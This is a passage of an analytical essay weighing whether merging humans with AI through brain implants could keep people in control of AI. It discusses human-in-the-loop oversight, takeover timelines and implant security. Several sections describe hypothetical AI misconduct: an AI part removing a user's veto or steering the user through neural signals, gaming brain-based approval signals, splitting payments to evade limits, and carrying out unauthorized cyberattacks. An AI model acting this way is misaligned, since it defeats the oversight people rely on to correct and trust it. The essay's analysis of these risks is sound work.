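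None of these experiments involved an implant. In more than 95 percent of the systems in the 2024 review, the AI gave advice and a person made the final decision. An implant could deliver the advice faster, but slow delivery doesn't seem to have been the problem. The results are weaker evidence about extra cortical layers, which might change how people judge the advice.

The experiments also measured performance rather than control. A hospital or an army might reasonably accept a few more mistakes to keep a person in charge, especially if it doubted the AI's goals. But it would perform worse as a result, and its competitors might not make the same choice.

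### Competitors that don't wait

One person's merger with AI doesn't stop anybody else from running an AI without a human, so companies would still face pressure to stop waiting for human approval. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, expects this pressure even if researchers succeed in making AI do what its users intend. In *Keeping Humans in the Loop*, a talk published by the research organization FAR.AI, he said that the same pressure might affect armies and governments.

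Schulman proposed building AI systems that ask for human approval before they do anything consequential, such as making a large payment or firing someone. The person would have to understand the reasons, drawbacks and benefits before pressing "OK", so the AI might need to teach them the background and perhaps quiz them. He called the idea deeply flawed, partly because people would want to drop a rule that slowed everything down.

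Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, thinks brain-computer interfaces could ease this pressure. According to FXStreet (2023), he argued that they would cut the time a message takes between person and machine from seconds to milliseconds. People could then take part in each decision and would have less reason to hand high-level planning to the AI. But judging a plan takes much longer than sending the answer, and Schulman's rule would add the time needed to learn the background.

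A writer who publishes as niplav, in *Brain-Computer Interfaces and AI Alignment*, adds that a faster interface gives people only a constant advantage, while AI keeps improving. If an interface makes a person *k* times faster at supervising AI, and the AI's speed doubles every *T* months, the gain lasts for

*T* × log₂(*k*) months.

Kurzweil says computing per dollar doubles every sixteen months. If AI speed did the same, a twofold gain in human speed from merger would last sixteen months, and a thousandfold gain about thirteen years. AI speed may not follow the price of computing, so these numbers are only illustrations. Thirteen years could still be very valuable if people used them to make AI safer in some other way.

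Governments could also require every powerful AI to have a human part. Merger would make this rule easier to obey, which might make it easier to pass. But much of the protection would then come from the rule rather than from merger, and the rule would have to be enforced against the people with the most to gain from breaking it.

### A thousand decisions a minute

Suppose a person is linked to an AI that manages supplies for a large company. The AI proposes a thousand decisions a minute about which orders to place, which prices to accept and which shipments to reroute. The link transmits each yes or no from the person instantly.

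The person still has to judge the proposals. If a considered judgment takes 30 seconds, they can decide two a minute, which leaves 998 of the 1,000 undecided. If they go by instinct and spend half a second on each, they can decide 120. They could approve the rest in a batch, but then they wouldn't really be deciding them.

They could instead let the AI act and check a random sample. Suppose that 1 percent of the decisions are bad and that the person always recognizes a bad one. With two checks a minute, they have about a 70 percent chance of finding at least one within an hour:

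1 − 0.99^120 ≈ 0.70

In an hour, the AI makes 60,000 decisions, about 600 of them bad, and the person checks 120. This may be good enough for mistakes that the company can reverse. But if one of those decisions is disastrous, the chance that the person checks it is only 0.2 percent.

Under Schulman's rule, the AI would bring only the consequential decisions to the person. If each takes ten minutes to explain, the person decides six an hour, or one in every 10,000. Those could well be the right six, but the person is relying on the AI to pick them honestly and explain them fairly. Fixed rules, such as a limit on payments, would help, but an AI could get around the limit by splitting one payment into several.

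The person could also set goals and limits in advance and leave the rest to the AI. Chief executives run companies this way, and it can give them a great deal of control, but it doesn't require an implant.

A supporter of full merger could object that the example treats the AI as separate from the person. If the AI is part of the person, then the person makes all thousand decisions, just as they make small corrections to their finger movements without consciously deciding to. But the parts of the brain that make those corrections don't have plans of their own. The thousand decisions would be the person's in a similar way only if the AI part reliably served the person's aims.

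### When the AI part has its own aims

niplav argues that merger can't be relied on to produce an AI that serves its user, because it is safe only with an AI that already does. An AI that pursues some goal as far as possible has a reason to remove anything that might interfere, including a person who can veto its plans. A close link would give it better ways to do so. Human brains evolved among other people who tried to manipulate them through speech and behavior, so they have some defenses against persuasion, but they have never had to defend themselves against signals written directly into their neurons.

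This argument assumes that AI systems are maximizers, which push a single measure as high as possible. niplav makes this assumption because researchers lack a satisfactory mathematical description of the alternatives. Today's AI systems don't clearly fit the assumption. A system that was only slightly misaligned might not try to remove anyone, but it could still nudge its user toward its own preferences, perhaps without the user noticing.

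José Delgado, the physiologist who stopped the bull, saw something like this in a patient. When he stimulated one place in the patient's brain, the patient turned their head and body as if looking for something. Delgado repeated the stimulation six times, and each time the patient took the movement to be their own and gave a sensible reason for it, such as looking for slippers. The case shows that a person can sincerely say "I did it" when an electrode caused the movement, though a single case with a simple movement doesn't show that an implant could supply someone with political opinions. Musk and Urban hoped that a merged person would experience the AI's ideas as their own, but that feeling would be no evidence that the person was in control.

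Musk's comparison with the limbic system doesn't remove the problem. As niplav points out, the limbic system isn't an agent that has different goals from the cortex and is more intelligent than it. The two also evolved together in bodies that survived or died as a whole, whereas a company could train an AI before connecting it to a user, and the AI could keep running after the user died.

Perhaps engineers could copy more of that arrangement by giving each person artificial layers that start with no goals and learn only alongside that person's brain. If this worked, the AI part might never develop aims of its own. The idea is appealing, but someone would have to show that this training produces layers without hidden goals, which is a problem in alignment research.

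A close link could also help with alignment, and niplav suggests three ways. The AI could present possible outcomes and read from the person's brain how desirable each one seems. The person could follow the AI's reasoning as it happened and object to suspicious steps. Or human minds could handle long-term planning, where misaligned goals might do the most damage, and leave short-term planning to the AI.

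The three ways merger might keep humans in control each have a weakness. An AI trained to get approval signals from a brain might learn to trigger them directly through a two-way link instead of doing things the person approves of. People would find it harder to follow the AI's reasoning as its concepts became less human. Putting people in charge of planning seems the safest of the three, but it would make the system slower than rivals that left people out.

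An implant that could only read from the brain would prevent the AI from writing to neurons, though the AI might still mislead its user through a screen, as it could mislead anyone. But such an implant would be more like a faster keyboard than a merger. Merger would also require letting the AI write to neurons, and that is the part that requires the most trust in the AI.

### Who else can reach the implant

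Even an AI with no harmful aims could end up serving someone other than its user. The company that makes an implant can usually change its software, often to the user's benefit. In the weeks after Noland Arbaugh received his Neuralink implant, many of its electrode threads pulled back from his brain, and he lost some control of his computer cursor. Neuralink restored it by changing how the software interpreted the remaining signals. If an implant also sent signals to the brain, the same access could let the company, a government with power over the company, or a hacker alter what users saw or felt.

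Security researchers have long worried that brain implants could be hacked. In 2016 Laurie Pycroft and colleagues at Oxford used the word "brainjacking" for unauthorized control of someone's brain implant, and warned that attackers might use existing stimulators to cause pain or change a patient's emotions. A year later, the FDA announced a software update for about 465,000 pacemakers in the United States because someone nearby with the right equipment could have reprogrammed them. The agency knew of no patient who had been harmed. But an attacker would gain far more from access to the thoughts of a minister or a banker than from control of a pacemaker.

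A maker can also harm users by ending support for its product. Second Sight, an American company, sold retinal implants that gave blind people limited vision. It stopped supporting the implants after running into financial trouble, leaving more than 350 users with devices they might not be able to repair. Someone who did much of their thinking with artificial layers would be in a worse position if the supplier went bankrupt or raised the price.

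Engineers can reduce these risks. An implant could have a physical off switch, fixed limits on stimulation, and software that changes only when the user and an independent inspector agree. It could also process everything locally and never connect to a network. Staying offline would protect people best, but it would rule out Kurzweil's layers in the cloud, which depend on a constant connection to computers that someone else controls.

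Implant security also affects whether merger would prevent a monopoly on intelligence, as Musk hopes. Widespread merger would make more people more intelligent, but it would not necessarily spread control. If a billion people merged through devices from two or three companies, those companies, or the states that regulate them, would have more power over individuals than any government has now. niplav cites a 2020 analysis that examines brain-computer interfaces as a possible route to a stable global dictatorship.

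### Whether people could keep control without it

These objections count strongly against the claim that merger would be enough to keep humans in control. Merger could still be necessary, despite its risks, if no other defense would work.

People could instead align AI without merging with it. If the AI part of a merged person has to serve that person's aims, merger needs much of the same research. Once researchers know how to make an AI serve people, they can use the method on a system in a data center, without surgery. Merger would help mainly if AI were only partly aligned, because close human supervision might catch some of the remaining faults. niplav accepts this use but treats it as a backup, since supervising a hostile AI a bit faster doesn't remove the need to build one that isn't hostile.

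Alignment methods are still imperfect, and nobody knows whether they will be good enough for superintelligence. This uncertainty is not a reason to prefer merger, which would depend on many of the same methods and on an implant as well.

Governments could also limit AI development. Hyperdimensional argues that strict limits would require an unprecedented amount of surveillance and coercion, and that people will probably "roll the dice" instead. Buterin likewise doubted that anything short of a very powerful world government could stop every small group from eventually building superintelligence. These are serious worries, but companies currently train the strongest systems on large numbers of specialized chips, which are easier to monitor than laptops.

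This pessimism also undermines the case for merger. If governments can't stop people from building powerful AI, they can't stop people from building AI that isn't merged with humans. Merger would then protect people only if merged humans could compete with every unmerged AI, and the experiments on human-AI teams give little reason to expect that. Musk seems to accept part of this point, since he doesn't want superintelligence to get too far ahead of the link. His defense therefore depends on some control over the pace of AI.

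A third option is to make people more intelligent without joining them to an AI. Its best-known advocates are Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who think superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone. In *Why would making humans smarter help?*, on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that the alignment problem is probably solvable but too hard for today's researchers. They think people one or two steps beyond Einstein or John von Neumann might solve it, mainly because they would be better at noticing when they were fooling themselves.

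AI companies hope that AI will do this research for them. Yudkowsky and Soares object that an AI able to solve the problem would be smart enough to be dangerous, and that nobody could reliably check its answer. They write that humans come "pre-aligned," because a modestly smarter person would still have a human brain with human emotions. Their plan has an important advantage over merger, because it adds no AI part that might have its own aims. It would also change people much less than the millionfold expansion Kurzweil expects.

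Most of the methods they have in mind are genetic. *Enhancing Human Minds for the Alignment Problem*, from If Anyone Builds It, lists research on embryo selection and gene editing, and describes its only item on brain-computer interfaces as speculation. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who wrote several of the listed articles, also includes interfaces in his *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods*. He compares the methods in a table and warns that its numbers are made up.

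In *HIA and X-risk part 1* (2025), Benson-Tilsen argues that more intelligence would make human extinction less likely. He says that making people less intelligent wouldn't reduce the risk, and that it would be a strange coincidence if the present level were the safest possible, so raising it would probably help. The first step is doubtful, because if AI is the main danger, a less intelligent species might have taken centuries longer to build it. niplav notes that many of the people now developing AI are already very intelligent, so they may be lacking something closer to wisdom. An interface that made everyone smarter would speed up AI development as well as safety research.

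Yudkowsky and Soares avoid much of this problem by insisting that AI development stop first. They don't think enhanced researchers could win a race against AI companies, and they expect the work to take years or decades. They admit that the plan may fail and that a group of enhanced people might try to seize power. They would want the group's members to be visibly altruistic and to work under carefully designed institutions. Truthdig's *Under a Mask of AI Doomerism, the Familiar Face of Eugenics* objects to the program's goal itself and complains that the book avoids mentioning Yudkowsky and Soares's hope of eventually building superintelligence.

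The plan does not offer quick protection, but it weakens the claim that merger is necessary. If the world can halt AI for decades, people will have several options, and merger will be one of the riskier ones. If it can't, merged people will face competition from the same unmerged AI systems as everybody else.

### Smaller uses for brain technology

The claim that brain technology could help is easier to defend, especially if the technology doesn't have to involve merger. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024), by Patrick Mineault and colleagues, sets out several possibilities. It starts from the observation that humans are the only known agents with general intelligence, and that they cope fairly well with unfamiliar situations, usually explore safely, and understand what others mean beyond their literal words. AI developers might therefore make their systems safer by copying some of what brains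 do.

Mineault and colleagues consider training AI on recordings of brain activity, imitating the brain's structure, and using neuroscience methods to study what happens inside artificial networks. The last approach, which requires no implants, may be the most immediately useful because neuroscientists have long experience working out what a complicated network is doing from partial measurements.

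Some evidence suggests that brain recordings can improve AI. In a 2019 experiment, Zhe Li and colleagues showed images to mice and recorded how neurons in the visual cortex responded. They then trained an image classifier to treat two images as similar when the mouse brain did. The classifier coped better with noisy pictures and with small changes designed to fool it. More recently, Omer Moussa and colleagues trained speech models on brain scans of people listening to stories, and the models became better at tasks that depend on meaning. Both results are encouraging, but a model that is hard to fool or good at understanding speech does not necessarily have safe goals.

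Brain recordings might eventually help people set AI's goals too. People who train AI often have to give an answer a single rating, even if they find it accurate, funny and slightly cruel. A recording could in principle pick up these reactions separately. Researchers would first have to learn which signals correspond to which reactions, and asking people several questions might work almost as well. Headsets that need no surgery might be enough for early tests.

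Such projects also have to compete with other safety research. niplav doubts that brain-computer interfaces are as promising as interpretability, the study of how AI systems work internally, which would be useful in many more situations. After collecting the arguments on both sides, niplav raised their estimate of the value of interface research for alignment by about half, though without much confidence.

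## How urgent each side thinks merger is

Kurzweil and Musk both treat merger as urgent, but for different reasons. Kurzweil thinks it is coming quickly, and that any delay in the technology behind it means more deaths and less happiness. Musk thinks it has a deadline, because a brain-computer link that arrives after AI has gone beyond human control may be useless.

### A cost and a deadline

In the introduction to his 2024 book, Kurzweil writes that the book's urgency "comes from the nature of exponential change itself". He points out that babies born that year will just be finishing college when the Singularity arrives. He wants people to prepare for an event that he expects a trend to bring at a roughly known time. His argument would still hold if the Singularity came in 2050 instead of 2045, though people would wait five more years for the benefits.

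Those five years could matter a great deal. About 60 million people die each year, most of them from diseases that become common with age, so if Kurzweil is right about how soon medicine will overcome aging, each year of delay in AI and medicine would mean tens of millions more deaths. If only merger were delayed, people would go without the wider experience for longer, and some would never have it. Kurzweil, who was born in 1948, would be 97 in 2045.

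The defense argument has a different structure. Call the year in which a working link reaches enough people *L*, and the year in which AI gets beyond human control *A*. Merger can protect people only if

*L* < *A*.

Kurzweil thinks the losses from waiting build up year by year. In the defensive argument, a year's delay might make no difference, or it might lose everything if it moved *L* from just before *A* to just after.

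Musk's comparison with apes suggests what missing the deadline could be like. He told Axios that even the jungles where apes still live are so narrowly defined that they are "sort of like big cages", and that this was one possible outcome for humans. If chimpanzees became as intelligent as people tomorrow, people would already own the land. Similarly, a link invented after an AI takeover might come too late, because the AI could decide whether anyone got to use it.

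The deadline is less precise in practice than in the formula. Companies and governments may hand over control gradually, so there might be no single year that everyone recognizes as *A*. Nobody knows how many merged people would be "enough" either. If the aim is to stop a few companies from monopolizing intelligence, it could take hundreds of millions of people.

### Machines first, brains later

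Kurzweil expects human-level AI in 2029, several years before the link to the brain, which he thinks superhuman AI will help build. According to the jacket of his 2024 book, AI will also become superintelligent during the 2030s.

This order doesn't worry him, because he doesn't think of AI as a separate party. "This is not an alien invasion of intelligent machines from Mars," he told the Council on Foreign Relations. People make tools to extend their reach, and he said smartphones are already "brain extenders." He thought the distinction between devices inside the body and outside it was arbitrary. On this view, people have been merging with their machines for years, and the 2030s will only bring the two closer.

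Someone who wants merger as a defense can't treat the distinction as arbitrary. A phone gives its owner access to AI, but it doesn't restrain an AI running on a company's servers. In 2026, for example, OpenAI's models worked together on cyberattacks that nobody had authorized. Murphy (2026) reports in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development* that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's CEO, gave these attacks as one of his reasons for a slowdown.

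If merger is meant as a defense, Kurzweil's order of events could bring the link too late, because AI might get beyond control between 2029 and the link's arrival. Relying on superhuman AI to build the link makes the problem worse, because people would have to trust that AI to design something that goes into their brains. If they could already trust it that far, they would have much less need of the link.

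Several well-known researchers now expect the machines at about the time Kurzweil does, or sooner. Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, expects artificial general intelligence (AGI) within two to three years, according to The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (October 2026). By AGI he means a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. His co-founder Shane Legg forecasts a less demanding "Minimal AGI", roughly an AI that can do the kinds of thinking a typical person can. Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (November 2026) reports that he thinks the chance of reaching it before 2028 is over 50 percent, and that his provisional estimate is 65 percent.

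Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, told an audience in Toronto that he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", as Forbes Australia reported in *'Sock puppets'* (November 2026). His warning is about control, so it bears most directly on *A*. Hassabis and Legg forecast what AI will be able to do, which doesn't settle when, or whether, people will lose control of it. In that remark, Christiano neither predicted that a takeover will happen by late 2029 nor put a number on the risk.

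Neuralink's plans for healthy users fall in the same few years. The company hopes to put its device in a healthy person by 2030, according to Bloomberg's *Musk’s Neuralink Plans Speech Trial, Nonmedical Brain Implant* (2025). Its president, DJ Seo, told a Seoul conference in 2025 that this might happen in about three to four years. *Don’t Let Elon Musk Implant a Device in Your Skull*, a hostile essay in Current Affairs, quotes him as saying that users would talk to an AI model by imagining speech, which would be faster than speaking aloud, and might hear the answer through earbuds.

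| When | What | Who expects or hopes for it |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2028 | Minimal AGI, more likely than not | Legg |
| 2028 to 2029 | AGI | Hassabis |
| 2028 to 2029 | First healthy person with a Neuralink implant | Seo |
| By late 2029 | High risk of an AI takeover | Christiano |
| By 2029 | AI at human level | Kurzweil |
| 2030s | Brains connected to artificial layers in the cloud | Kurzweil |
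| 2045 | Human intelligence expanded about a millionfold | Kurzweil |

Seo's hope and Hassabis's forecast cover the same two years, but if both came true, merger would lag far behind AI. AI would match people at every kind of thinking at about the time that one healthy volunteer had an implant for sending it commands, and the volunteer would still hear its replies through the ears.

Musk's statements make the schedule look even tighter. In January 2026 he said that "we have entered the singularity", Kahn (2026) reports in *Welcome to the singularity*. About 21 people had his company's implant at the time, so he can't have meant Kurzweil's Singularity, which requires merger. Kahn describes the more common meaning, a point at which AI drives technological change faster than people can keep up. If that point has already come, there may be little time left to build a defense.

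### From thirty users to a million

Neuralink's patient counts give a rough idea of how long it might take for implants to become common. The company had 12 recipients worldwide in September 2025, according to Reuters' *Musk's Neuralink says 12 people have received its implants* (2025), and at least 30 by November 25, 2026. If *n* people have an implant now and the number doubles every *T* months, it will reach *N* after

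*T* × log₂(*N*/*n*) months.

Going from 12 to 30 people in fourteen and a half months means doubling about every 11 months. Reaching a million would take 15 more doublings, or nearly 14 years at that rate, which is about 2040. Forlini's count of about 26, published four days earlier, gives a doubling time of 13 months and a wait of just over 16 years, so a difference of four people moves the date by almost three years.

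Choosing another starting point moves it much further. Reuters gives seven recipients for June 2025, and Neuralink reported 21 in January 2026.

| Growth measured over | Doubling time | Time from 30 users to a million |
|---|---|---|
| June to September 2025 (7 to 12 people) | about 4 months | about 5 years |
| September 2025 to November 2026 (12 to 30) | about 11 months | about 14 years |
| January to November 2026 (21 to 30) | about 19 months | about 24 years |

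The range is so wide partly because the numbers are tiny. They also come from clinical trials, so they depend on how many patients regulators and hospitals will let Neuralink treat, and are a poor measure of how many people want an implant. Current Affairs mentions a waiting list of 10,000. At one doubling every 11 months, Neuralink would need more than seven years to treat that many people. The pace could change sharply after a successful pivotal trial, and implants could stop after a serious injury.

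The history of the cochlear implant suggests that 14 years would be fast. American regulators first approved one in 1984, and the worldwide total took almost forty years to reach a million, even though the implant treats a common condition and doesn't go into the brain.

A million users, about one person in 8,000, also wouldn't be enough for merger to work as a defense. With today's kind of implant, they would be using it to move cursors. Reaching a billion users would take another ten doublings, or about nine more years at the same rate.

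Higher production and automated surgery could speed this up. Reuters reported that Musk said Neuralink would start "high-volume production" and move to entirely automated surgery in 2026. Adding about nine people between January and late November is not high volume, but a robot that did the whole operation would remove one limit, the supply of neurosurgeons.

A device that needed no surgery would matter more because it could spread much faster. Apple sold its first million iPhones in 74 days. If Merge Labs or Subsense built a device that worked through a cap or a headset, the growth of Neuralink's trials would be no guide to how quickly people adopted it. Regulators would still want evidence that the device was safe, particularly if it involved gene therapy or particles in the brain.

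AI could also do much of the research. Kahn writes that AI is already shortening the time it takes to tackle a scientific problem, and in October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematical papers by one of its models, addressing more than 370 open problems. Mathematics is the easiest case, though, because proofs don't require testing on patients. AI might design a better electrode in an afternoon, but researchers would still have to leave it in a living brain for a few years to see whether scar tissue formed around it.

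Faster research has another drawback for the defense, because it brings *A* closer too. Suppose that at today's speed the link would take 14 more years and AI would get beyond control in five. If AI makes all research twice as fast, those times fall to seven years and two and a half, and the loss of control still comes first. For the link to come first, AI would have to speed up work on implants far more than work on AI, and AI research is probably easier to speed up, since most of it happens on computers.

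### Whether to slow AI down

Kurzweil is against slowing AI. At the Council on Foreign Relations, he described banning the technology and slowing it down as the extremes and rejected both. In March 2023 an open letter asked all AI laboratories to pause, for at least six months, the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. Kurzweil (2023) explained in *My opinion on delaying AI development for large language models* that he hadn't signed it because he thought the phrase "more powerful than GPT-4" was too vague to be practical. He also argued that anyone who agreed to a pause might fall far behind companies or countries that didn't, and that a pause would hold up work in medicine, education and renewable energy. He believed more tailored measures could address the safety concerns.

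His complaint about vagueness was fair, but it is the easiest to fix. A rule could limit the computation used in training, although the amount of computation becomes a poorer guide to what a system can do as developers learn to use it more efficiently. The coordination problem, essentially the one Vinge described in 1993, is much harder to solve. It most weakens the case for a voluntary pause that only some companies join. Governments that could monitor one another's data centers would have less reason to fear falling behind.

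How much weight to give the lost benefits depends on how much safety a delay would buy. Suppose, very generously to Kurzweil, that advanced AI would put an end to all deaths as soon as it arrived. A year's delay would then cost about 60 million lives, out of 8.2 billion people alive. Counting only those people, the delay would still be worth it if it lowered the chance of AI killing everyone by more than

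60 million / 8.2 billion ≈ 0.7 percentage points.

A reduction of 0.7 points is small if the danger is anywhere near as great as Christiano thinks, though a takeover wouldn't necessarily kill everyone. An extra year might lower the risk by much more than that if researchers found out how to detect hidden goals, but it might not lower the risk at all if companies simply waited. So Kurzweil's argument from lost benefits is strong only if the risk is small or the extra time would do little to reduce it.

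In his plan, slowing AI would also delay merger, because AI is supposed to help build the link. People who want merger as a defense have less to fear from a slowdown, because neuroscientists could keep using existing AI systems while companies held off on building much stronger ones.

Supporters of the defense argument can meet the deadline either by bringing *L* forward with faster work on implants or by pushing *A* back with slower AI development, and a year gained either way helps equally. A World Economic Forum article (2017) placed Musk among those who regard building a machine smarter than yourself as, in Bostrom's phrase, "a basic Darwinian error". People who hold that view have an obvious reason to delay such a machine.

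Slowing AI, unlike hurrying the implants, also gives every other defense more time, including alignment research, and doesn't put patients at risk. Musk has tried to hurry Neuralink. In February 2022 he told its staff, "we are simply not moving fast enough." He was reacting to an article about Swiss researchers whose implant had helped a paralyzed man walk, so he may have been thinking of rivals and patients rather than of AI. Current Affairs quotes a Reuters report from later that year in which employees blamed rushed schedules for botched operations on animals. The US Department of Agriculture found no evidence of animal welfare violations. With human patients, haste could even move *L* further away, just as Jesse Gelsinger's death in a 1999 trial set gene therapy back by years.

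But a slowdown would have to be long. If AI became uncontrollable as soon as it reached human level, people would need to hold it back for the six years or so between Kurzweil's dates for human-level AI and the link, far longer than the six months the 2023 letter called for. If the link takes until 2040 or later, which seems more likely given how slowly interfaces have improved, the slowdown would have to last more than a decade. By then alignment researchers might have worked out how to control AI without implants.

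### Musk's record on slowing AI

Musk has repeatedly called for AI development to slow down while building AI himself. TIME's *Elon Musk Signs Open Letter Urging AI Labs to Pump the Brakes* (2023) reported his support for the pause that Kurzweil rejected. About two weeks before the letter appeared, he incorporated his AI company, xAI, which is now part of SpaceX.

The same thing happened on a larger scale in 2026. In August SpaceX completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool. *Not 'Used to Losing'* (Pearl, 2026), citing a report in The Information based on five anonymous insiders, says Musk told Cursor's staff that xAI had fallen behind and that they were there to help it catch up. Less than a month later, on September 12, Amodei published an essay arguing that the industry "must slow the pace" of making AI models more capable. He feared that AI able to improve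 itself would outrun the companies' ability to control it. Musk and Sam Altman both backed him. Musk wrote "Dario is right" in a post on X, according to *Musk Backs Anthropic CEO's AI Slowdown Call* (Prior, 2026).

Musk had little to lose by supporting this, because a company that is behind has something to gain when the leaders slow down. His worry is probably sincere, since he already opposed building superintelligent AI in 2015, years before he started xAI. His company also faces the coordination problem Kurzweil described, so he can consistently want everyone to slow down while refusing to do it alone.

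Musk's reported remarks to the Cursor staff are harder to defend. Landymore (2026), in *Elon Musk Just Said Something About AI That's Literally Incomprehensible*, also drawing on The Information, writes that Musk said AI would inevitably become impossible for humans to control one day, and that SpaceX therefore had to build it first. Landymore objects that if nobody can control the AI, it makes little difference who builds it. Musk may have meant that whoever builds it first can at least shape its values before losing control, though Landymore found no such argument in the reported remarks. That argument would support winning the race and working on alignment, but it would give little reason to merge, because a faster link to an uncontrollable AI wouldn't make it controllable.

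Musk's companies are also helping two competitors he wants to slow down. SpaceX rents data-center capacity to Anthropic and Google, and in November 2026 he reportedly renamed its AI engineers' group chat "Sell Compute Because We Can't Compete", according to International Business Times UK's *Elon Musk Reportedly Renamed SpaceX AI Engineers' Group Chat* (2026).

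## What each side would count as success or failure

Kurzweil and Musk want different things from merging with AI, so they could agree on when it happens and still disagree about whether it has gone well.

Kurzweil wants intelligence and conscious experience to grow, and he wants humans to share in that growth. Intelligence and experience are separate aims because a machine might solve harder problems than any person without feeling anything. Musk wants humans to survive, to keep up with AI well enough to understand and take part in what it does, and to direct what happens. Neither man has written out his aims in quite this form, but this summary fits most of what they have said about merger.

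The two criteria give quite different verdicts on five imagined futures:

| Future | By the progress criterion | By the defense criterion |
|---|---|---|
| AI is safe and follows human direction, and nobody has merged with it | Disappointment: intelligence grows, but not in humans | Full success |
| Nearly everyone has merged, but the AI part steers | Success, if the AI part belongs to the person | Failure: people survive and keep up, but they don't direct what happens |
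| Only a few people have merged | Partial success: most humans have no share in the growth | Success for the few at most, failure for everyone else |
| The merged beings are no longer the people who began | Growth, but not for the people who hoped to gain from it | Failure: the people who wanted protection are gone |
| AI has replaced humans entirely | Failure, unless the machines count as human | Complete failure |

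### Futures in which people remain

If AI is safe and does what people want, nobody needs a defense against it, and implants for healthy people would turn out to have been an unneeded precaution. Musk said in 2019 that even benign AI would leave humans behind, so he might object that people in this future haven't kept up. But the AI explains its plans, and people make the big decisions. Anyone who still wants humans to be as intelligent as the AI wants growth for its own sake, which is Kurzweil's aim.

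The verdict changes if the AI is kind but makes the decisions itself. Carnegie Mellon roboticist Hans Moravec expected something like this. According to The Futurist (1999), he predicted that robots would do all human work by about 2050 and give people unprecedented wealth, health and pleasure. He also thought people might end up like pets or animals in a nature preserve, surviving in comfort without keeping up or directing anything. Musk has called life as a house cat a good outcome, but presumably only compared with worse ones.

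If AI were safe but nobody merged with it, Kurzweil would be disappointed, though the outcome would not be a disaster. People would probably live longer and see more, but the growth in intelligence would happen outside them. In 2005 Kurzweil wrote that superhuman intelligences would seem like devoted servants to people who stayed unenhanced, and that meeting those people's wishes would take only a trivial part of the available intellectual power. In a dialogue in the same chapter, an AI from 2048 offers to be more than a "transcendent servant" to a woman from 2004, and she replies that just a servant "doesn't sound so bad". Many readers probably agree with her, but by Kurzweil's criterion she would be missing nearly everything.

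Suppose instead that nearly everyone merges and the AI part is in control. Kurzweil expects the artificial part to dominate anyway. If human intelligence has grown a millionfold by 2045, living neurons will account for about a millionth of it, and in 2005 he expected the artificial part to be trillions of trillions of times more powerful than unaided human intelligence by the end of the century. He doesn't see this as a loss of control, because he counts the artificial part as the person. Musk's criterion is met only if the AI part serves the person's own aims, which merger doesn't guarantee. The two men could therefore disagree about whether the outcome was a success, even if the people in it were content.

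Both sides would count it as a failure if a company or a government steered the merged humans. In his 2001 essay *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil listed "who is controlling the nanobots?" among the main dangers. He warned that someone could put trillions of undetectable nanobots in a population's food or water and use them to monitor or even control people's thoughts.

If only a few people merge, Kurzweil's verdict should depend on whether the rest turned down a cheap merger, and with it a share in the growth, or were excluded because they couldn't afford it or its owners kept them out. Torres (2026), in *The “Merge” With AI Has Already Begun*, expects the rich to keep everyone else out. The verdict on merger as a defense depends on who counts as "humans". If only some humans need to direct what happens, a merged elite would count as success. But Musk has spoken of democratizing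 intelligence and of the danger of a single Superman, so he seems to mean most people. A merged elite would pose much the same kind of threat to everyone outside it as AI would.

### Moravec and Page on succession

Succession means that AI replaces humans as the leading form of intelligence, with no humans merged into it. Musk sees this as the disaster that merger is supposed to prevent, but some people who care about the growth of intelligence welcome it.

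Moravec (1999), in *Robot*, called intelligent machines "children of our minds" and expected them to surpass humans by 2050. He reasoned that we will want them to outdo us because they are our children. When an interviewer suggested that such machines might bring about our demise, he replied, in an answer quoted by Elon University, that the robots would be "a continuation of us" and would no more mean our extinction than a new generation of children means the extinction of the adults before them.

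The comparison with children works for some kinds of succession and not for others. Parents grow old and die whether or not they have children, and the children don't usually cause their deaths. The comparison would be fairly apt if people gradually had fewer children over several centuries and chose to leave the world to machines, but not if the machines took the land and energy that people live on. Also, when a new human generation replaces an old one, humans don't go extinct.

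Moravec also assumed that the machines would "share our goals and values". If they didn't, their takeover of the world would be a conquest rather than an inheritance. Alignment researchers are trying to make machines share our values but can't yet guarantee it.

Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, reportedly holds a similar view. Astral Codex Ten's *Should The Future Be Human?* (2024) recounts an argument he had with Musk about it at Musk's 44th birthday party in 2015. Page described a future in which humans eventually merge with intelligent machines, and many kinds of intelligence compete for resources until the best wins. Musk said that in that case the machines would destroy humanity. Page called him a "specieist", someone who favors humans over the digital life forms of the future. Musk answered, "Well, yes, I am pro-human." The disagreement apparently ended their friendship.

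Page's reasons are known mainly from other people's accounts. One comes from the physicist Max Tegmark's 2017 book *Life 3.0*, and Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'* relays it by quoting a Wall Street Journal essay. In Tegmark's account, Page argues that digital life is "the natural and desirable next step" in cosmic evolution and that restraining digital minds would be wrong. Torres adds that Page thought the outcome would almost certainly be good if people left such minds free.

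Calling the step natural doesn't make it desirable because, as Hume argued, what is the case doesn't by itself establish what ought to be. Saying that the best would win doesn't help either, because a competition for resources selects whatever is best at getting resources. Rats that arrived on ships have wiped out many species of island birds, but few people think this makes rats the better animals.

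The charge of speciesism is more serious. The philosopher Peter Singer popularized the word in the 1970s to describe ignoring an animal's suffering simply because the animal isn't human. If digital minds can suffer, ignoring their suffering because they run on chips would be a similar prejudice, and Page would be right to object. But Singer asks for equal consideration of similar interests, and more than eight billion people have an interest in staying alive. Someone with no preference for humans could still object to a future that killed those people, so Musk conceded more than he needed to when he accepted the label.

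The Wall Street Journal essay describes the people untroubled by succession as a niche group with influential members. Musk isn't obviously one of them, though Oligarch Watch's *The billionaires who think humanity is just a warm-up act* quotes him as posting that AI bots "will be more human than human". He may have been partly joking, since the phrase is the motto of the company that makes artificial people in the film *Blade Runner*.

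### Why growth in intelligence should require humans

Page's position is awkward for Kurzweil because Page could accept nearly everything in the progress argument. In Kurzweil's six epochs, each stage produces the next, but those in one stage don't have to take part in the next. The apes from which humans descend, for example, had more intelligent descendants without becoming more intelligent themselves.

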